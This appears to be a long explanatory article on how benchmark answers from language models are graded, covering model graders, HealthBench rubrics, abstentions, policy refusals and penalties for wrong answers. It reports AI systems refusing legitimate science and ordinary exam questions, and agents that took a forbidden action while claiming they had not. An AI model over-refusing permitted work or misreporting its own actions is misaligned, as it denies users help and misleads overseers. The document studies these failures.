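Exact match gives the point only if the response and the reference contain the same characters, so the toxicologist's answer scores zero. Most graders therefore standardize both texts before comparing them. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) tests reasoning models on short-answer questions and grades them with a program that converts answers to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and consults a hand-checked list of aliases. Such a list could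 equate NAC with acetylcysteine, but the toxicologist's answer would still fail because of the unit and the remark about timing.

With a numeric tolerance, the grader extracts the number, converts the unit and accepts any value close enough to the reference. The toxicologist's dose now passes, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. The starting dose of oral acetylcysteine is 140 milligrams per kilogram, so a model that confused the oral and intravenous routes would answer 9.8 g, which is 6.7% too low. A 10% tolerance would accept that mistake, while 5% would reject it.

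A computer algebra program can test whether two formulas are equivalent by subtracting the reference from the response and simplifying. If the result is zero, the two are equal, so √2/2 matches 1/√2. The program may fail to simplify a complicated difference and reject a correct answer, but trying several random values in both formulas catches most such cases. The test can also accept an answer that should fail. If the question asks for the factors of *x*² − 1, a model that returns "*x*² − 1" passes because that expression is equivalent to the factored form.

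### Comparing meanings

A language model grader, like those used for HLE and SimpleQA, can handle the unit, the abbreviation and the remark about timing at once. Many projects use one only where simpler methods fail. In *SearchHorizonBench*, for example, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) scored exact matches automatically and sent most of the remaining answers to a model.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), 258 of 500 answers matched the reference exactly and another 28 matched a listed alias. A model graded the other 214, and the researchers checked those grades by hand and confirmed 210. In one of the remaining four cases, the grader rejected a correct answer because the reference was defective. In another, which was borderline, it accepted an answer that came with incorrect extra information.

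Specialist answers are often hard to grade because they include information that isn't in the reference. If the reference gives only a drug and dose, an answer could match both and add "infused over an hour", which is harmless, or "injected over one minute", which would be dangerous. The grader's instructions need to specify whether an answer with a wrong addition still earns the point.

### How often graders are wrong

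Liang and Kawaguchi checked 150 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that 94.0% had an unambiguous reference answer and that automatic matching agreed with human judgement on 91.3%. The program wrongly rejected nine answers and wrongly accepted four, so it understated accuracy by about three points. Some of these 13 mistakes may have come from the nine questions with ambiguous references rather than from the matching. Liang and Kawaguchi had also made grading easier by discarding long answers and filtering out 18.7% of candidate questions for ambiguity before the check.

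Adding a language model to exact matching can reverse the direction of the error, so that the grader accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark on finding details in crowded images, graded answers with exact matching first and then with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting grades agreed with a human audit on 96.4% of 1,800 responses. Of the 64 disagreements, 61 were wrong acceptances, which raised the measured accuracy from 44.1% to 47.3%.

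When a grader accepts wrong answers, weak models gain the most because they give more of them. In the *VisualNeedle* audit, the grader accepted 6.1% of wrong responses and rejected 0.4% of right ones. If those rates held for every model, a model with a true accuracy of 20% would score 24.8%, and one at 90% would score 90.3%. The measured gap between them would be about 65 points instead of 70. Rejecting right answers also narrows the gap, because it takes more points from the stronger model.

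Rates of agreement were similar in other recent checks. In *DynamicDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from videos, a model grader and a blinded human reviewer gave the same grade to 91.5% of 71 final diagnoses. Both could choose "accurate", "partial" or "not accurate", so they could recognise an incomplete diagnosis without giving it full credit.

### Strict and loose grading

The invented question shows what happens as grading becomes more lenient:

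| Grading rule | "10,500 mg of NAC, infused over an hour" (right) | "Acetylcysteine, 9.8 g" (wrong route) | "Acetylcysteine, usually around 10 g" (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Right drug or alias, dose within 5% | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Right drug or alias, dose within 10% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Right drug or alias, any dose | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

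The 5% rule accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, but it also accepts the vague answer because 10 g happens to be within 5% of the reference. A model grader could reject the vague answer if its instructions required a definite dose for this patient. The instructions would also have to allow for legitimate rounding, which is hard to specify in advance for every question.

Loose grading can reward a model for an answer it didn't really give. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five responses to one question in which the model reported finding nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to include the reference answer. A grader that looks only for the reference answer would mark all five correct. On a random sample in the same study, the automated grades matched people's settled judgements in 92 of 99 cases.

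People struggle to apply very precise rules. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a response had to identify the right clause of a document for the right reason. An annotator who applied this rule by hand agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35 of 50 responses. The researchers kept the rule because the scorer had followed it as written in all 15 disagreements. They also reported every result under two looser rules. Reporting results under several rules is a useful precaution on any benchmark, because a model that loses its lead under a slightly looser rule may only be better at matching the expected wording.

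### Rubrics and HealthBench

A question such as "Should I see a doctor about this cough?" has many good answers, so a single reference answer doesn't suit it. A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria. For HealthBench, a prominent example that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one criterion that gives 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

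A language model judges each criterion separately as met or not met. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics, and the rubric gives 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viruses, 8 for listing warning signs and 5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted. It subtracts 8 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A response that gives the explanation and the warning signs earns 15 of 20 points, or 75%. If it also suggests leftover antibiotics, its score drops to 35%.

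A response that only suggests leftover antibiotics scores −40%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench includes such negative scores when it averages across conversations, then limits the average to between 0% and 100%.

The criteria can only penalise mistakes that their writers anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting clinical errors into responses to 500 HealthBench questions, and found that the rubrics could miss important ones. Real errors may be easier or harder to catch than inserted ones, but any fixed list of criteria has this limitation.

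### Comparing HealthBench's grader with physicians

OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the test data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each case combines a conversation, a response and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Simple agreement would be misleading here, because a grader that always answered "met" would be right in 77% of cases. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which measures how well the grader identifies the "met" and "not met" cases separately and averages the two scores. Always answering "met" would score about 0.44, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1.

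Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 when compared with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 when compared with each other. That supports using GPT-4.1 in place of a single physician, but any one verdict could easily be wrong. Random mistakes largely average out over thousands of conversations, but consistent leniency does not.

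Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether models could identify incomplete medical responses, and they did little better than chance. When a model and a clinician both judged a response incomplete, they cited the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Checking one specific criterion, as HealthBench's grader does, may be easier than judging overall completeness.

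### HealthBench's successors

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of chatbots for advice on care, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' responses scored 43.7, although they had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version for clinicians scored 59.0. The gap between a model's score and 100 therefore doesn't measure how far the model falls short of a doctor.

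HealthBench Professional also corrects for length, because a longer response has more chances to satisfy the positive criteria. The formula in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) subtracts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter responses. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) found that medical training raised one model's score on the original HealthBench by 9.9 points, but by only 4.6 after a length adjustment. Some of the extra length may be useful to patients, so setting the size of the penalty requires a judgement about how much brevity matters.

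In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics rather than from translation or differences between countries. One rubric subtracted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for stopping a medication but also subtracted 10 for it, which made full marks impossible.

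An overly specific rubric can make good advice lose points. In one conversation about chest pain, a machine-translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 responses from 18 models met this criterion, which was worth 9 points. When the rubric was changed to require 119, the Japanese ambulance number, 48 responses met it. The other six told the patient to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number. Despite such errors, the models' overall ranking stayed similar, since all the models lost points on the same faulty criterion.

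Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations with verdicts that physicians had settled after discussion. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a version of F1, while individual physicians scored 0.756 when compared with each other. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a mistake by either physician can lower their agreement. The best grader was probably about as accurate as one physician, since two physicians who each reach the settled verdict 86% of the time, and make independent mistakes, would agree with each other only about 76% of the time. Regrading the same response against the same criterion reversed 7.3% of the verdicts.

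### When the grader and the model share a family

A grader's mistakes can change a ranking if they favour one developer's models. This can happen when the grader and a model it grades come from the same family, since such models are especially likely to share misconceptions. A reference answer reduces the problem because the grader doesn't have to know the answer itself, but it still has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose a family of models has learned that carbocisteine, a different drug, is another name for acetylcysteine. If one of them answers the overdose question with "carbocisteine, 10.5 g", a grader from the same family could wrongly accept it.

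High agreement between related graders doesn't show that their grades are correct, because they may make the same mistakes. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), two graders agreed on 98.5% to 99.2% of one group of responses, but both were Claude models, as was the model that wrote the questions. If two graders are each wrong on 10% of responses, they agree 82% of the time if their mistakes are independent and 100% of the time if their mistakes are identical.

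Testing for family bias requires graders and models from at least two families, along with expert verdicts on the same responses. The useful figure is how often each grader accepts answers that the experts marked wrong. In this invented example, each grader belongs to the family of the model with the same letter:

| | Accepts wrong answers from model A | Accepts wrong answers from model B |
|---|---|---|
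| Grader A | 12% | 6% |
| Grader B | 8% | 7% |

Grader A is six points more lenient towards its own family. Grader B is also more lenient towards model A, by one point, perhaps because model A's wrong answers are closer to being right. Subtracting that point leaves a five-point difference that suggests family bias. Detecting a difference this small takes roughly a thousand wrong answers from each model, which is a lot of work for experts.

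*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) has a suitable design for testing grader bias, though it includes only five tasks. GPT, Claude and Gemini models each graded the responses of all three, and so did a clinician. The clinician reconsidered any verdict that differed from the grades of at least two models. A test for bias should use the clinician's first verdicts, because the models' grades influenced the final ones.

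Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues provide slight evidence that model judges do not automatically favour related models. They asked model judges to choose between pairs of medical responses without a reference answer. Their 70-billion-parameter medical model won 41.4% of its comparisons with Google's MedGemma when the judge was Gemma 4, a relative of MedGemma, and 28.9% when the judge was the unrelated Qwen3.8. The related judge was therefore less favourable to MedGemma.

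## What counts as declining to answer

Before a grader can compare a response with the reference answer, it has to establish whether the response contains an answer at all. The question about the drug and the blocked liver enzyme, whose reference answer is 5, could draw any of these replies:

- "I don't know."
- "That depends on the dose, which you haven't given."
- "Is the drug injected or swallowed?"
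- "No drug blocks CYP3A4 completely, so the question has no answer."
- "Probably 5, but I'm not sure."
- "I can't help with questions about drug interactions."
- no text, because the model reached its length limit.

If a benchmark awards points only for matching the reference, every reply except "Probably 5" scores zero, even though the other replies show quite different things about the model.

### Abstentions and rejected premises

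A model that replies "I don't know" has declined to answer, but it might still be able to answer correctly. An evaluator can test this by asking again and requiring a guess. SimpleQA grades "I don't know" replies separately as "not attempted", which Wei and colleagues define as a response that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

FrontierMath gives models little room to decline to answer. Epoch AI forces a model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and ends the conversation at 1,000,000. A wrong answer scores no lower than a missing one, so a stuck model might as well guess.

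A claim that information is missing can be checked. The reply about the dose makes a pharmacology mistake, because the dose cancels out when one exposure is divided by the other. If the question had left out the injection, a reply pointing this out would be correct, but the grade "not attempted" covers both replies.

A request for clarification can be justified or unjustified in the same way, but it also depends on somebody replying. Most expert benchmarks allow only one response, so evaluators never learn whether the model could have used the missing detail. Gu and colleagues count asking for missing information and stating that it is missing as the same kind of abstention.

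Rejecting a false premise is closer to answering than to declining. If someone asks in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the best reply is that she won only two. Kirichenko and colleagues count this as an abstention because the reply points out why the question can't be answered. But the reply also makes a factual claim, and if the premise is true, that claim is wrong. SimpleQA's definition would then treat the reply as incorrect, since denying that an event happened contradicts a reference answer that gives its date.

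### Hedged answers and blank outputs

If the reference answer is 5, SimpleQA grades "Probably 5, but I'm not sure" as correct and "Probably 10, but I'm not sure" as incorrect, because the second reply contradicts the reference despite the hedge. Kirichenko and colleagues' definition of abstention includes "communicating uncertainty or caveats", so a grader that followed it could class both replies as abstentions. A correct but hedged reply could then raise a model's accuracy on one benchmark and lower its coverage on another. Recording a hedged answer as an abstention also discards the model's best guess.

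Whether a blank output counts as declining to answer can depend on what caused it. *BioTIER* (2026) introduced a test with 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which evaluates a model called Beam on this test, counts a blank reply as a refusal if the call to the model succeeded. If the output is missing because the model hit a length limit or the software failed, the attempt scores zero, even on a request the model should refuse.

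### Policy refusals in capability scores

A policy refusal can come from the model, if it was trained to decline, or from a separate filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allows an unusually direct look at the effect of filters, because the two versions have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). Fable 5, the public version, has filters for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to a small group of partners, does not have the relevant filters. When a filter flags a developer's question to Fable 5, the developer gets a refusal by default, but can choose a fallback that passes the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

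Vals AI, a company that tests models, used this fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA and MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks that refusals affected most. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, placing second, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, placing 94th.

These two scores imply that Fable 5 refused between 38% and 44% of the questions. It must have refused the 37.6% that the fallback model answered correctly, and it can't have refused the 55.56% it answered correctly itself. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so the filters account for almost all of Fable 5's missing points. Someone who saw only the 55.56% would conclude that one of the strongest models of its time was worse at graduate science than dozens of older ones.

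Evaluators can also leave refused tasks out of the score. The next table adds this third option to Vals AI's scores, including those reported for a later version in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The last column is calculated from the published scores and task counts.

| Benchmark and model | Fallback answers count | Refusals count as failures | Refused tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89% to 100% |
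| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, named for the work of keeping online services running, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 41.8%. Those 67 may have been easier than the rest, so 41.8% isn't a fair estimate of its ability on the whole benchmark. A customer can expect a score of 22.9% with the fallback switched on and 10.7% without it. An evaluator needs a version without filters to measure what the model itself can do.

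A fallback can also hide how often a filter intervenes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, although 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on its own, so the substitution lowered the score only slightly. For ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 result because the filters block the task.

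Artificial Analysis (2026) included fallback answers in Fable 5's score of 53% on HLE and disclosed that they covered 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8, which gave the fallback answers, scored about 46% on the whole benchmark. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it contributed about four of the 53 points.

Some refusals come partway through a task. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands. If another model takes over, both contribute to the result. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to tell which model had done the work.

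Filters also change between versions. Anthropic loosened the security filters for Fable 5.1 to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities, which could raise a score without any improvement in the model.

### Refusals of legitimate science

The problem affects more than one model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task with different targets, such as a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

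They attribute the refusals by Anthropic's models mainly to the route users take to access the models, rather than to the models' weights. Almost all of these refusals (99.8%) fell under the same safety-policy code, and they seemed to follow a few standard templates. Changing the general instructions moved the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with at least 26.7 for three models from other companies. This is consistent with a filter that ignores the instructions, though training could also produce uniform refusals.

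Evaluators disagree about how much refusals affect legitimate science. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional dangerous ones. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's services all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. This is partly because the dangerous tasks were written to get past superficial screening. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that most publicly available models seldom refuse legitimate questions, and that the ones they do refuse are usually close to dangerous topics. But Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond show that a strict filter can block a large share of ordinary exam questions.

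Refusals are most likely, and matter most, in tests of dangerous knowledge. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at a task called Screening Evasion, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused on any task. Scoring refusals as failures would make the older model look more capable. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model on practical virology, it reported a score of 52.0% and no refusals, so readers could rule out refusals as the reason for the missing points.

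### Silent inaction in AgentAbstain

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, can also decline by not acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second is the same task with a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. To pass this second task, the agent has to refuse, ask for clarification or flag the problem. If the task involves an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, the agent must also not take that action. A program checks the actions, and GPT-5.4 grades the final message.

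When agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs and took the action anyway in 19.7%. In another 2.6%, they took the action but claimed they had not, so a grader that read only the message would count these runs as abstentions. In the remaining 17.8%, they took no critical action but gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Liu and colleagues count silent inaction as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Giving it half credit hardly changed the ranking of models, which had a correlation of 0.958 with the original ranking (1 means the same order). Giving it full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809. Claude Opus 4.7, which was rarely silent, then dropped from second place to fifth. Kimi K2.5 was silent in 37.6% of runs, and its score rose from 33.5% to 57.6%.

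Full credit is probably too high a score for Kimi K2.5. It also had the lowest success rate, 64%, on the tasks it should have completed, so it may sometimes have stayed silent because it could not finish the task rather than because it was declining to act. But when a bank transfer should not go through, a silent agent is clearly better than one that sends the money.

The treatment of technical failures mattered much less. Liu and colleagues excluded 83 runs, fewer than 1% of the total. Of these, 77 ran out of turns, four had empty outputs and two were policy refusals. Counting them as failures produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.993 with the original, although the top two models, which were practically tied, swapped places.

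### How accurately graders detect abstention

GPT-5.4 detected abstentions more accurately than Kirichenko and colleagues' grader, which was right 88% of the time. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.4 matched the majority of three human annotators on 196 of 200 responses. It wrongly counted the other four as abstentions. In a smaller check with different annotators, it matched the majority on 78 of 80. Across both checks, it agreed with people 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GLM-5 and 87.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

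These figures may make the grader look somewhat more reliable than it is. GPT-5.4's prompt included whether the agent was supposed to abstain, and Liu and colleagues had revised the grading instructions over several rounds of checking. However, in their test, telling the grader a task's category changed only about 1.5% of the verdicts.

A grader with 88% accuracy is not accurate enough for a benchmark on which models rarely abstain. Suppose that 5% of responses are abstentions and the grader misjudges 12% of both abstentions and answers. It will correctly label 4.4% of all responses as abstentions and wrongly label another 11.4%, which gives a measured abstention rate of 15.8%. Even a grader with 97% accuracy would give a rate of 7.7%.

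A fixed response format lets a program grade answers without interpreting prose. Some *BioSecBench-Refusal* tasks require the agent to return either "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE" with reasons from a set list. However, the instructions mention a possible biosecurity concern, which may make an agent more cautious than in ordinary use.

### A classification for benchmark records

Evaluators can keep these responses apart by recording the type and cause of each one before they assign any points:

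| Response | What it shows | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The model withheld an answer, though it may have had a correct one | Abstention from uncertainty |
| Statement that information is missing | How the model understood the question | Abstention for missing information, noting whether anything is missing |
| Request for clarification | The model found more than one reading, or needs a detail from the user | Request for clarification, noting whether it was justified |
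| Rejected premise | What the model believes about a fact | Answer, correct only if the premise is false |
| Hedged answer with a candidate | The model's best guess and some doubt | Answer, with the stated confidence recorded separately |
| Policy refusal | A safety rule applied | Policy refusal, noting whether the model or a filter refused, with any fallback answer stored separately |
| Empty or cut-off output | A length limit, a software fault or an unexplained block | Technical failure, or policy refusal if the logs show a block |
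| Silent inaction by an agent | Restraint or an inability to finish | Silent inaction, separate from explicit abstention |

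## How non-answers are scored

Most benchmarks give zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. An evaluator can change this by subtracting points for wrong answers. The size of the penalty determines how high the chance of a correct answer must be for answering to score better on average than abstaining.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being correct, giving that answer earns on average

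*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This break-even probability is the confidence threshold, *t*. An evaluator who wants a particular threshold can rearrange the formula to find the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

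| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering pays above | 0% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The same threshold works without negative marks if an abstention earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses another version, with 1 − *t* points for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns *p* − *t* on average. All three versions reward the same decisions because they differ only in scale and zero point.

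Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

Human exams have also long penalized wrong answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several that do or once did. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That puts the threshold at 20%, the same as the chance of guessing right at random. India's JEE Main, an engineering entrance exam, gives 4 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. The threshold is again 20%, but its multiple-choice questions have four options, so a random guess gains a little on average. The AMC 12, an American mathematics contest, gives 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer, so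 a contestant should answer when more than 25% sure.

### Two models on the same 100 questions

Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 51 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 60 | 51 |
| 0.29 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 20 | 42 |
| 3 | −60 | 24 |
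| 9 | −300 | −30 |

A has nine more right answers than B but also 31 more wrong ones, so they tie when the penalty per wrong answer is 9/31, or about 0.29. B scores higher at any larger penalty.

The two models may have the same knowledge. Suppose they give identical answers to the 60 questions that B attempts, and A also guesses on the other 40 and gets 9 right (22.5%). Those guesses are worth making if the threshold is below 22.5%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.29.

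At a penalty of 9, both models score less than a model that never answers. As Ravikumar points out, a model beats constant abstention only when its accuracy on attempted items is higher than *t*. A's accuracy of 60% is enough for penalties below 1.5, and B's 85% is enough for penalties below about 5.7.

Real models can differ by more than this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Plain accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by 4.6 points, although it made almost four times as many mistakes. A penalty of 0.09 per wrong answer would reverse the order.

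When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy without that instruction therefore did not mean that it had less knowledge.

### The rules in use

SimpleQA's summary measure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the accuracy on attempted questions. A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers. B answers 51% of all questions correctly and is right on 85% of those it attempts, so its F-score is 0.64. A's F-score is 0.60 because both of its figures are 60%.

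The F-score also has a threshold for guessing, but it depends on the model's current score. With *c* correct answers, *n* attempts and *N* questions, the F-score equals 2*c*/(*N* + *n*). One more attempt adds 1 to *n* and, on average, *p* to *c*, which raises the score only if *p* is more than half the current F-score. For B the threshold is 32%, so guesses that succeed 22.5% of the time would lower its score. A model with an F-score of 0.10 would gain on average from guessing whenever it is more than 5% sure. Weaker models therefore gain from less certain guesses, and the threshold never exceeds 50%, however harmful a wrong answer would be. On the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o has an F-score of 0.38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.35, but a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet well ahead.

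LAB-Bench separately reports accuracy on all questions, precision (accuracy on attempted questions) and coverage (the share of questions attempted). Each multiple-choice question includes an option for insufficient information, which counts as an abstention. Accuracy is precision multiplied by coverage, so B's 51% accuracy is its 85% precision times its 60% coverage. Coverage minus accuracy is the share of wrong answers, so readers can work out the score under any penalty. The wording of the insufficient-information option is awkward, though. If a question is sound but the model can't answer it, the information is sufficient, and no option accurately describes why the model is abstaining.

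Precision is a poor target on its own because a model could reach 100% by answering one question correctly and abstaining on the rest. Another attempt raises precision, on average, only if its chance of being right is higher than the model's current precision.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, penalizes wrong answers in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Instructions before each question tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

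The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Abstentions and partly correct answers both score zero. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and answering "25" instead of "24.8" counts as partly correct.

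In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude Opus 4.1 had 36% but came first on the index, with 4.8. The published rates imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 31% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Fable 5, using an older model's answers as a fallback, later ranked first with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. These figures imply that Claude Fable 5 and its fallback got about 22% of all the questions wrong. In version 1.1, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

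Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The rate is easy to misread because it doesn't measure how much a model knows. Model A has a rate of 100% because it never abstains, and a model with 99 right answers and one wrong answer would have the same rate. Model B's rate is 9/49, or 18%. The lowest rate on the company's list was 1%, for a model called MiniCPM5-1B, which means that it abstained or gave a partly correct answer on nearly every question it didn't get fully right.

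| Measure | Model A | Model B | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.60 | 0.64 | Half the current F-score |
| LAB-Bench's precision | 60% | 85% | The current precision |
| LAB-Bench's coverage | 100% | 60% | Always pays |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 42 | 50% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −60 | 24 | 75% |

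### Risk–coverage curves

Unlike these measures, a risk–coverage curve can show whether B is better than A at abstaining on questions it would get wrong, or only abstains more often. The evaluator collects an answer and a confidence for every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The curve plots this error rate, or risk, against coverage, the share of answers included.

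B's results give a single point, a 15% risk at 60% coverage. If A's 60 most confident answers include nine mistakes, A's curve passes through the same point, and A could match B by withholding its other 40 answers. If they include 20, A's confidence is a worse guide to its errors, and withholding the other 40 would leave it with a 33% risk.

A change that raises coverage and lowers risk improves the score at any penalty, as long as the model's released answers score better on average than abstaining. Terven and colleagues achieved this on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by training a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Mean coverage rose from 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter to 30.9% with the new component, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the new component beat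 the filter but still scored below abstaining on every question.

Ranking models by a curve has two drawbacks. It requires a confidence score for every answer, which many benchmarks don't collect. It also measures how well a model could choose which questions to answer, not which ones it chose to answer, so a model that never abstains can have an excellent curve and still give users all of its mistakes.

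### The argument that grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that right-or-wrong grading is one reason why language models still state falsehoods confidently. They published a preprint in September 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The argument has four premises:

- Training on text leaves a model unsure of many facts, even if the text contains no mistakes.
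- When a benchmark marks responses only as right or wrong, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.
- Most influential benchmarks mark responses this way.
- Developers select and tune their models according to benchmark scores.

They conclude that developers will keep producing models that guess as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this.

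A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If that text usually gives a date when someone's birthday comes up, the model learns to give a date too. For a person whose birthday never appeared in the text, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by using the model as a classifier. They construct a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and class a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

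error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *v* − *δ*

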